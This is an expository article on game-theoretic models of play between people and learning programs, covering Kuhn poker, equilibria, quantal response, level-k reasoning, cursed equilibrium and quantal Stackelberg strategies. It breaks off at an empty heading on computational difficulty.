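# Game-theoretic models of interaction between humans and learning AI systems

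## Games with hidden information between a person and a learning machine

Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Theorists call all such situations games, including card games, negotiations and price wars. In a growing number of games, one side is a person and the other is a machine that learns, as when someone plays poker against a program or a driver meets an automated car at a junction. Each side lacks some information in these games. The program cannot see the player's cards, for example, and the driver does not know what the car is about to do. People also make mistakes and run out of time to think, which the classical theory leaves out.

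John von Neumann laid the foundations of game theory in 1928. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced much of its vocabulary in a 1944 book.

### Players, strategies and what each side can see

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe a player as an agent who makes decisions in the game, and a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason. When chance affects the outcome, the relevant figure is the expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability of each outcome. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. A pure strategy fixes each choice, while a player using a mixed strategy randomises with set probabilities.

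A game tree shows the order of moves and treats chance events, such as the deal in a card game, as moves by an extra player. To represent what the players cannot see, theorists group the points of the tree into information sets, each containing the situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). The player must therefore behave the same way in all the situations in a set. If every information set holds a single situation, as in chess, the game has perfect information. Otherwise it has imperfect information.

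Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information, even though no player holds a hidden card. One can draw rock-paper-scissors as a tree in which one player moves first and the other moves without seeing that choice. The second player then has three situations in one information set, and the game is unchanged. The same applies to the driver and the automated car if they commit to their moves at the same moment.

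Players may also be uncertain about the game itself. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished imperfect from incomplete information. Information is imperfect when players have not seen some earlier moves, including moves of chance, and incomplete when they do not fully know the rules, such as each other's payoffs. In Harsanyi's example, two competing firms do not know each other's costs. Each firm must form a belief about the other's costs, then a belief about the other's belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding a chance move at the start that draws both firms' costs from a probability distribution known to both. Each firm sees only its own costs. The firms' uncertainty about payoffs is now uncertainty about a chance move, so the new game has imperfect information.

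This conversion matters for machines because a person often does not know what objective a program's developers trained it to pursue. However, its usual form assumes that both sides start from the same probabilities. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, calls the argument for that assumption "a matter of faith". It is not obvious that the assumption holds for a person and a program with quite different histories.

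### Best responses and equilibria

In a zero-sum game, such as poker between two people, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, and the players' interests may partly coincide. The meeting at the junction is general-sum because both sides want to avoid a crash.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that players act independently and showed that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise.

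Turocy and von Stengel illustrate the need to randomise with the example of a software vendor who can inspect a customer for licence breaches. The vendor's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. Without inspections the customer cheats, cheating makes inspection worthwhile, inspection makes the customer comply, and compliance makes inspection wasteful. In the only equilibrium, the vendor inspects with probability 0.1 and the customer cheats with probability 0.2, giving the vendor an expected payoff of −2 and the customer 0. Each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between their two choices. A heavier penalty for cheating therefore lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection but does not change the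 rate of cheating.

The result changes if one player can commit. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, knowing that the follower will observe it and best-respond. Suppose the vendor publicly commits to a 10% inspection rate. The customer is then indifferent between complying and cheating, and theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers (at a rate slightly above 10%, the customer would strictly prefer to comply). The customer complies, and the vendor's expected payoff rises from −2 to −0.1. Commitment can also hurt the follower. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, two chip makers each earn $16 million when they choose their output simultaneously, but if one commits first to high output, it earns $18 million and its rival earns $9 million.

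In zero-sum games, the leader's advantage disappears if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) note in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions then coincide for rational players. They also point out that a follower can learn the leader's strategy by playing or watching, without an announcement. A program with a fixed strategy is in much the same position as a leader when the people it faces have time to study it.

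### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand, which researchers still use as a test case. The deck has three cards: Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes 1 and receives one card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player may pass or bet 1. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet, and the higher card wins 2. After a pass, the second player may also pass, and the higher card wins 1. If the second player bets instead, the first player must fold or call.

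Each player has six information sets. For instance, a first player with the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. Kuhn counted 27 pure strategies for the first player and 64 for the second. Most are plainly bad, such as those that call a bet with the Jack, and removing them leaves eight for the first player and four for the second.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. It always bets or calls with the King, bluffs with the Jack one time in three after a pass, and calls with the Queen one time in three after a bet. The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability γ from 0 to 1 of betting with the King. In each, the first player bluffs with the Jack with probability γ/3 and, after passing with the Queen, calls a bet with probability (1 + γ)/3. When γ = 1, the first player always bets with the King, bluffs with the Jack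 one time in three, and calls with the Queen two times in three.

The bluffing rate of one third comes from the same indifference condition as in the inspection game. Suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. The first player always bets the King and bets the Jack a third of the time, so the bet is a bluff with probability 1/4. Calling therefore wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, and folding also loses 1. The second player should always call if the first player bluffs more often than this, and always fold if the first player bluffs less often.

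With both players at equilibrium and γ = 1, the six equally likely deals give the first player these average results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

The first player's results sum to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 per hand. Kuhn thought it plausible that this disadvantage comes from having to take the initiative. But if the bet is twice the ante, the first player never bluffs in equilibrium and the game is even.

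### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value of a zero-sum game as a number v such that player 1 can guarantee receiving at least v and player 2 can guarantee paying at most v. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem, which Papadopoulos (2015) restates, shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value if players may randomise.

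In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player an expected payoff of at least v, the value of the game. At equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so no other reply can earn the opponent more. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the player cannot get less than v if the opponent switches to another reply. The player does not need to know anything about the opponent or assume that the opponent is rational.

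This guarantee is only a minimum, and an equilibrium strategy may never do better. For example, against a timid second player who never bluffs with the Jack and never calls with the Queen, the equilibrium strategy still loses 1/18 per hand. A best response, which bets every Jack and folds the Queen to any bet, wins 1/6 per hand. The difference, 2/9, is the exploitability of the timid strategy, meaning how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent could win against it. But the best response can also be exploited. If the second player adapts by calling with the Queen and bluffing with every Jack, the first player goes from winning 1/6 per hand to losing 1/2.

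An equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee in a general-sum game. In the inspection game, the vendor's equilibrium strategy yields −2 on average, but only if the customer cheats at the equilibrium rate. That strategy leaves the customer indifferent between cheating and complying, so the customer loses nothing by always cheating. The vendor's expected payoff then drops to −9.6, which is worse than the −6 the vendor could have secured by inspecting every time.

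A game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. Turocy and von Stengel describe two firms choosing communication equipment. High-bandwidth equipment pays 2 if the other firm also buys it and 0 if not, while low-bandwidth equipment pays 1 regardless. It is an equilibrium for both firms to buy high-bandwidth equipment, and also for both to buy low-bandwidth equipment. A firm that follows the better equilibrium while the other follows the worse one gets 0. Equilibrium play is therefore not a safe default for a machine that cooperates with a person, and the machine's payoff depends on predicting what the person will do.

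### Two senses of a learning machine

Some machines do all their learning before they play against people. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. One influential self-play method, counterfactual regret minimisation, goes through the game repeatedly and, at each information set, shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over these rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Milec and colleagues credit the method with making superhuman programs possible for no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^160 decision points. If the developers then freeze the strategy, the program learns nothing about the person it plays. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) criticise precomputed equilibrium strategies in general for ignoring how opponents are seen to play, even when that play reveals weaknesses.

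Other machines adapt to their partner during play. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) tested how quickly a learner playing first in Kuhn poker could exploit six simulated opponents. One version of the learner estimated how often the opponent bluffed with the Jack and called with the Queen, then played the best response to that estimate. Another chose among seven ready-made strategies according to their past winnings. Against a typical opponent, the estimating version needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit, while the other had still not done so after 900. Even so, learners that stopped exploring after 50 hands did nearly as well as possible over matches of up to 400 hands.

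Even 200 hands is a long time in a match against a person, which lasts a few hundred hands at most. The opponents in the experiment also never changed their strategies, which made the learner's task easier than it would be against people. A person who keeps losing to the same trick may well stop falling for it, and then both sides are adapting at once. Whether such play ever stabilizes is a separate question.

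Many systems combine the two approaches, starting from a strategy learned beforehand and adjusting it as they observe their partner. Interpreting an experiment still requires knowing whether the system was adjusting its strategy during play. A match against a program with a fixed strategy can show how well people cope with strong play, but not how they cope with an opponent that is learning about them.

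### What it means to outperform a person

A machine can beat a person for different reasons, one of which is that it may calculate better. Kuhn solved his simplified poker game on paper, but nobody can do that for Texas hold'em. A program that gets close to the equilibrium in hold'em has an advantage even if it has no model of how people play.

The machine may also have more information than the person. Farina considers a variant of Kuhn poker in which the dealer tells the first player the second player's card. If both players know of the change and play perfectly, the value of the game to the first player rises from −1/18 to +1/9. This advantage comes from the rules rather than from greater skill, so a fair comparison of abilities has to remove it.

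In repeated play, the side that adapts faster can exploit the delay before the other reacts. A machine may also have a better model of its opponent, perhaps fitted to records of earlier players, so it can predict from the first hand that people in the second seat will tend to be timid. A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. A program with a fixed equilibrium strategy can calculate better than every opponent and still win far less from a weak player than a cruder program with a good model of that player's mistakes.

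Modelling those mistakes means giving up the usual assumption that a player always chooses the action with the best expected result. Herbert Simon introduced the alternative, bounded rationality. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) summarises his argument that people "satisfice", meaning that limits of cognitive ability, time and knowledge lead them to take the first option that meets some aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. In game theory, "bounded rationality" now covers any choice that departs from the best response because of errors, short reasoning, imperfect memory or biased valuation. That is too broad to predict anything by itself, so theorists use narrower models, such as quantal response, in which people choose noisily but favour better actions, and level-k reasoning, in which they think only a few steps ahead about what the other player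 will do.

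## Models of a person who errs or reasons only a few steps

Nash equilibrium assumes that a player correctly predicts how the other side plays and chooses a best response to that prediction. Models of human choice relax one assumption or the other. In a quantal response equilibrium, people predict correctly but choose with some error. Under level-k reasoning, they choose the best response to a prediction that is usually wrong. In other models, people's predictions are right only on average, or people look only a few moves ahead.

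### The logit rule

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response to experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. Their answers followed the true difference but became more random as it shrank. Game theorists replaced intensity with expected payoff. In the most common version, the logit rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff):

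probability of action a = exp(λ × payoff of a) / sum of exp(λ × payoff) over all available actions

When λ is 0, every term equals 1 and the person picks at random. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1 and the rule becomes a best response.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet from someone who never bluffs. Calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the logit rule makes the probability of calling 1/(1 + exp(λ)). That is 0.5 when λ is 0, 0.27 when λ is 1 and 0.05 when λ is 3. The rule also makes a mistake less likely when it loses more. If the bet were three times as large, calling would lose 4, and the probability of calling when λ is 1 would fall from 0.27 to 0.05.

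The logit rule can be derived by assuming that a person perceives each action's payoff with some random error and picks whichever action looks best. The choice probabilities are exactly logit if the errors are independent and all come from the same extreme value distribution (a particular lopsided bell curve). The errors may be real misjudgements or stand for motives the modeller left out, such as altruism or a dislike of risk.

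Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A λ of 1 therefore gives different probabilities when payoffs are measured in cents than when they are measured in dollars. Even when the unit is the same, Goeree and colleagues see no reason in advance to expect the λ that fits one experiment to fit another with different people. An alternative, the power rule, makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ. Only the ratios of payoffs then matter, so the unit makes no difference, but the payoffs must be positive.

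### When both players err

The logit rule describes one person's response to a given opponent. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) models both players as noisy, with each anticipating the other's noise. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of strategies in which both players give quantal responses to each other, and the paper proves that one always exists. As the errors shrink, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, and in almost all games it selects just one.

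In a simple prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 12 and the other player earns nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4 + p less on average than defecting. In a symmetric logit QRE, p therefore satisfies p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(4 + p))). When λ is 0.4, p is about 0.16, and when λ is 4, p is practically zero.

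In other games, each player's errors change what the other wants to do. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use a lopsided version of matching pennies, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time, because only that keeps Column indifferent, and Column plays Left one time in six. If the prize of 9 were only 1, Row would still play Up half the time. So the size of the prize has no effect on the player who stands to win it, which seems odd. Solving the logit equations for several values of λ gives a different picture:

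| λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

When λ is 1, Column errs by playing Left more than one time in six. Up then gives Row a higher payoff than Down, so Row plays Up more often than Down. Column expects this and plays Right more often than Left, but not often enough to remove Row's advantage from playing Up. A larger prize makes Row play Up more often. Similarly, in the inspection game, a heavier penalty for cheating lowers the QRE rate of cheating but leaves the Nash rate unchanged.

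Errors can also move play far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe two firms that each name a price between 60 and 160. Both end up selling at the lower price. The firm that named it sells one unit, and the other sells a fraction of a unit. Undercutting always pays, so the only Nash equilibrium is 60, whatever the fraction. But if the fraction is 0.8, undercutting gains little, and each firm's tendency to price too high makes high prices less costly for its rival. With a λ estimated earlier from a different game, the average QRE price is 128 when the fraction is 0.8 and 78 when it is 0.2. People in the laboratory averaged 121 and just under 70, respectively.

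QRE assumes that both players make errors, which may suit a game between two people better than one between a person and a strong program. Milec and colleagues study quantal Nash and quantal Stackelberg equilibria, in which only one side errs.

### Errors in games with several moves

A player who has to act several times can be modeled as choosing noisily among complete plans, but such a player would blunder at rarely reached points even with a great deal at stake. A terrible move at such a point barely lowers a plan's average payoff, so the player would follow that plan almost as often as a sound one.

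McKelvey and Palfrey avoided this in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) by applying the noise separately at each information set, as if a different agent of the player made each choice. Each agent favours the action that is better from that point on, and expects all later agents, including the player's own, to err. They called the result an agent quantal response equilibrium.

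The centipede game is an example of the calculation. Two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot or passes, which doubles the pot and gives the other player the chance to take. If both always pass, player 1 gets 640 cents and player 2 gets 160. The predictions below come from Goeree and colleagues, who fitted the power rule to the observed rates, with λ at 1.16.

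| Move | Player | Payoffs to players 1 and 2 if that player takes | Predicted probability of taking | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40, 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 20, 80 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 160, 40 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 80, 320 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

One solves the game backwards. At the last move, player 2 compares 320 from taking with 160 from passing, and takes with probability 0.69. At the third move, player 1 can take 160, or pass and receive 80 with probability 0.69 and 640 otherwise, an average of about 253. Passing is the better choice, so player 1 takes only 37% of the time. If both players were perfectly rational, the same backward reasoning would have player 1 take at the first move. Here, player 2's 31% chance of error at the last move makes passing attractive at every earlier move.

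Agent QRE depends on how one draws the game tree. If λ is 0 and a person chooses among A, B and C in one step, each has a probability of 1/3. If the person instead chooses first between A and "not A", and then, after "not A", between B and C, A has a probability of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, although the options are the same. This conflicts with the invariance principle, the view that such differences in presentation should not affect a game's solution.

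Every action in an agent QRE has positive probability, so play can reach every information set, and players can always infer something about the hidden cards from an opponent's move. This inference can fail when the opponent is a program with a fixed strategy that does not err. If the program never bets, the expected payoff of calling a bet is undefined, because it depends on which cards the program bets with. A model therefore can't use that payoff to describe how a person would respond to a bet.

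Milec and colleagues solve this by using counterfactual values. For each situation in an information set, they multiply the payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player were trying to reach it, then add the results without dividing by the total probability. If the opponent never allows play to reach a set, every action there has a counterfactual value of zero, so the modelled person chooses evenly among them. The model therefore gives a response at every information set, which algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation need in order to run.

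This solution models people as more careless in rare situations. In the earlier example, the player with the Queen faces someone who bets every King and never bluffs. That situation arises in one deal out of six, so the counterfactual values are −2/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1/6, and with λ at 1 the probability of calling rises from 0.27 to 0.46. The same λ therefore describes different players in the two versions. It is also unclear why people should take less care over a decision just because it seldom arises.

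### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people know how others play, including the noise in their choices. This is plausible after some experience but less so when people first meet. Goeree and colleagues quote an experimentalist who likes the quantal response part of the model but not the equilibrium part.

Unlike equilibrium models, level-k models do not require players to have correct beliefs about how others will play. A level-0 player does not think about the other players and usually chooses at random. Every higher-level player assumes that the others reason exactly one step less and best-responds to them, so a level-1 player best-responds to level 0 and a level-2 player to level 1.

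The standard illustration is a game in which many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players guess 50 on average. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

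In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, players can believe that others reason at different levels. A level-2 player knows that both level-0 and level-1 players exist, and a level-3 player allows for all three lower levels. In the Poisson version, the share of level-k players in the population is exp(−τ) × τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. Players know the relative shares of the levels below their own but ignore their own level and those above.

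With τ at 1.5, for example, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. Their average guess would be 40, so the level-2 player guesses 26.7.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
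| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model fall more slowly and never approach 0, because even the most sophisticated players expect some others to guess at random.

Level-k reasoning also applies to games with hidden cards. In Kuhn poker, suppose a level-0 player chooses each available action half the time. A level-1 second player then bets with every card after a pass, since a random opponent folds half the time, and calls a bet with the Queen, since half of such bets are bluffs. A level-2 first player exploits this by passing with every card, then folding the Jack to the bet that follows and calling with the Queen or King. This player wins an average of 1/3 per hand, but would lose an average of 1/18 if both sides played the equilibrium. The model does not specify how a level-3 second player would respond to a bet, since that player expects never to see one.

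All these predictions depend on the modeller's choice of level-0 behaviour, and they do not account for experience. In the pricing game, a level-1 firm sets a price of 133 if the higher-priced firm sells 0.8 of a unit, and 90 if that firm sells 0.2. Each higher level undercuts the one below it by about one. Prices in the more competitive 0.2 version started near 90 but kept falling as people learned. Goeree and colleagues therefore recommend level-k for first encounters and equilibrium models for people who have had time to adjust. The two approaches are related, since successive levels in the pricing game converge to the QRE if each level gives a quantal response instead of a best response.

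### Neglecting what others know

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models mistakes that arise from hidden information, a source of error that neither QRE nor level-k reasoning singles out. In the model, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name refers to the winner's curse. In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, such as an oil field, the highest bidder tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, and someone who overlooks this bids too much.

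The mistake is easy to calculate in a used-car sale. The seller knows whether the car is good or bad, but the buyer knows only that good and bad are equally likely. A good car is worth 100 to the seller and 120 to the buyer, and a bad car is worth 0 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. The price is 50, and the sale goes ahead only if both agree.

The seller agrees only if the car is bad. A rational buyer realizes that any car on sale is therefore worth 20, and refuses. A fully cursed buyer correctly expects the seller to agree half the time, but believes that good and bad cars are equally likely to be on offer. This buyer therefore values the car at 70 on average, agrees, and loses 30 whenever a sale takes place.

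A parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures the degree of neglect. In this example the car seems to be worth 70χ + 20(1 − χ), which is more than the price when χ is above 0.6. When χ is 0, the model gives the usual equilibrium for games with private information.

Cursed and quantal players make different mistakes in the card game. In the earlier example, the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet from someone who bets every King and never bluffs. A fully cursed player ignores what the bet reveals and thinks the opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. Calling a bet of any size then seems to break even on average, which is better than folding and losing 1, so the player always calls. A quantal player would call less often as the bet grew. Against a program that bets only with strong cards, a cursed player could therefore lose much more than a quantal player.

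### Limits on foresight and memory

People may also make mistakes because the game is too long or complicated to work through. In Jehiel's *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (2003), players make correct forecasts, but only about the near future or averages.

Limited foresight applies even to a person acting alone. In Jehiel's example, the person can go Down, receive 1 and stop, or go Up, receive nothing and face a second choice. One option then gives 2 immediately, but the best that can follow is a loss of 1/2. The other gives nothing immediately but leads to a final choice between gaining 2 and losing 1. The best plan is to go Up, choose the option that gives nothing immediately and then take the 2.

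Suppose the person can see only one choice ahead. They know from experience that after Up they would forgo the immediate payment at the second choice, though they cannot yet see why. They cannot see the final choice either, so they give equal weight to 2 and −1 and value Up at 1/2. Down pays 1, so they go Down and earn half of what they could have. Similarly, chess and checkers programs search only some moves ahead and then score the position by rough criteria, such as who has more pieces.

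In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, people lump situations together and learn only how the opponent behaves on average across them. Jehiel's example has three moves, at each of which a player can end the game. The payoffs to A and B are:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A ends the game at move 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B ends the game at move 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| A ends the game at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
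| Nobody ends the game | 0 | 4 |

A rational B knows that A will end the game at move 3, and so ends it at move 2 for a payoff of 2. But suppose B does not distinguish A's two decisions. A continues at move 1 and stops at move 3, so B learns, correctly, that A continues half the time. B therefore expects continuing to yield the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5, so B continues and gets only 1. A also does worse, receiving 2 instead of 8/3. B's mistake resembles the cursed buyer's, since both know how often the other side acts but not when.

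Some theorists represent a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's last move determines the next state. "Tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs only two states.

Suppose a player meets tit for tat in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperating throughout earns 700. The best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 705, but an automaton needs 100 states to count the rounds. A two-state automaton does best by cooperating throughout, since defecting throughout earns 408 and alternating earns 600. A limit on memory can therefore produce cooperation without goodwill or error.

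Liu and Halpern (2023) applied the idea to wildlife protection in *Strategic Play by Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*. They modelled a ranger and a poacher, who choose which sites to visit, as automata that can randomise. With enough memory, the automata learned to play the Nash equilibrium. With less memory, they behaved more like people, for instance visiting sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there and avoiding sites where something bad had happened. These behaviours improved the automata's results, which suggests that some apparently irrational behaviour may be a sensible response to limited memory.

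### The dispute over what QRE rules out

The most serious methodological objection to any of these models is that QRE, in its general form, can fit any data. That form allows errors with almost any distribution, as long as they average zero, and logit is just one choice. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, for any finite game with simultaneous moves and any set of choice probabilities above zero, one can construct errors that make those probabilities a QRE. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, but requiring both rules out some behaviour.

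In a 2005 example from Goeree and colleagues, one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The person judges the better action correctly but overvalues the worse one by 2 with probability 0.9 and undervalues it by 18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, yet the person picks the worse action 90% of the time. A modeller can match any observed frequency by changing the probability.

Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit in a single game is little evidence for QRE unless the assumptions about errors had already ruled out many patterns of behavior. They did not regard this as a refutation of QRE.

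Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote their 2005 paper in response to an earlier draft. They proposed regular QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities directly instead of the errors behind them. Every action must have a positive probability, and probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. If an action's expected payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same, that action must become more likely. An action with a higher expected payoff must also be more likely than one with a lower expected payoff. This last condition, monotonicity, rules out the rigged example.

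In the lopsided matching pennies game, these conditions require Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. Only one-sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy both conditions, so the data could easily contradict the model. The prisoner's dilemma is a much weaker test, because regular QRE excludes only cooperation rates of 50% or more. Haile and colleagues also describe a game with three actions per player in which even logit QRE allows almost any split between two of the actions, as long as the equilibrium action is at least as likely as the other.

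Monotonicity is reasonable but not certain to hold. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and a person judges the last two almost perfectly but the first with normally distributed errors of variance 10. That person chooses the worst action about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. People might well judge a familiar action more accurately than an unfamiliar one. Goeree and colleagues accepted that such cases are possible but knew of no systematic evidence for them. Friedman and Mauersberger's *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* later added symmetry across players and actions to the four conditions, which narrows the predictions while keeping logit QRE as a special case.

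The two camps largely agree that a better test is to compare behaviour across several games while holding the error distribution fixed. Raising Row's prize, for instance, must then make Up more likely. But errors may grow with the stakes, which would make a fixed distribution a doubtful assumption. Researchers have often estimated a new λ for each version of a game instead, which restores some of the freedom to fit whatever people do.

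## Equilibria when only the person is boundedly rational

Milec and colleagues defined two equilibria in which the program is fully rational and the person makes errors. The equilibria differ in whether the program accounts for how its own strategy affects the person's errors.

In a quantal Nash equilibrium (QNE), the program best-responds while the person gives a quantal response. The program could not earn more by changing its strategy if the person's choice probabilities stayed the same. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE), the program commits to the strategy that pays best once the person has given a quantal response to it. Let u(s, r) be the program's expected payoff when it plays s and the person plays r, and let QR(s) be the person's quantal response to s. The conditions on the program's strategy σ are then:

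QNE: u(σ, QR(σ)) ≥ u(s, QR(σ)) for every strategy s

QSE: u(σ, QR(σ)) ≥ u(s, QR(s)) for every strategy s

In a zero-sum game between two rational players, the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are equal. A rational opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, so the program can only maximize its worst-case payoff. A noisy person sometimes picks other replies, and does so more often when these mistakes lower the person's own payoff by less. The program can therefore make mistakes more common by committing to a strategy that reduces how much the person loses from them.

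### A zero-sum game in which the two differ

In an example from Milec and colleagues with λ = 0.92, the program chooses a row and the person chooses a column. The table shows the program's payoffs, and the person's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −5 | 8 | −4 |
| Y | −5 | −4 | −4 | 8 |

The value of this game is −4.5, which the program can guarantee by playing X and Y equally often. The next table compares that strategy with a commitment to play X with probability 0.885.

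| Person's action | Person's payoff (equal mixing) | Probability | Person's payoff (0.885 on X) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.499 | 4.115 | 0.305 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.499 | 4.885 | 0.618 |
| C | −2 | 0.001 | −6.62 | 0.000 |
| D | −2 | 0.001 | 2.62 | 0.077 |

When the program mixes X and Y equally, it averages −4.4836. X and Y give it the same expected payoff against the person's probabilities, so it cannot gain by switching, and the strategies form a QNE. If the program commits to playing X with probability 0.885, it averages −4.4760, the most it can get. This commitment is therefore a QSE, and by symmetry so is playing Y with probability 0.885.

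The improvement comes from column D. Under equal mixing, D gives the person 6.5 less than the best action, so the person hardly ever chooses it. Under the commitment, D gives only about 2.3 less, and the person chooses it 8% of the time. The program loses only 2.62 when the person chooses D, which more than makes up for its larger losses to B.

The commitment is not a QNE. Against the person's new probabilities, Y would give the program −3.38 and X would give it −4.62, so a program that took those probabilities as fixed would switch to Y. But the person would then respond to the switch, and the advantage would disappear. The QSE is also hard to find by gradual improvement, because moving from equal mixing towards X first lowers the program's payoff, to about −4.489 when the probability of X is 0.7, before raising it.

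In a QSE the program may even play an action that is worse than another whatever the person does. In a second example, the program's payoff from X is −2 if the person takes the first of two actions and 8 if the person takes the second. Its payoffs from Y are −2.2 and −2.5. If the program always plays X, the second action is 10 worse for the person than the first. A person with a λ of 1 almost never takes it, and the program gets −2.00. If the program plays Y 85% of the time, the difference shrinks to about 1.2. The person then takes the second action 22% of the time, and the program averages −1.89. A QNE never includes an action like Y, because such an action is never a best response.

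A program can also do worse by playing a QNE than by ignoring the person's errors. Milec and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which, with λ at 1, the program's only Nash strategy plays the first action with probability 1/6 and earns 1.6438 against the noisy person, while its only QNE strategy plays that action with probability 0.1744 and earns 1.6366. Starting from the Nash strategy, the program would gain by shifting towards the first action if the person's probabilities stayed fixed. But those probabilities change as the program shifts, and when it reaches the QNE, where no further gain is available, it earns less than it did at the start. Rescaling the payoffs produces such a game for any λ. In the experiments, however, QNE strategies usually beat Nash strategies against noisy opponents.

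### How hard the equilibria are to compute

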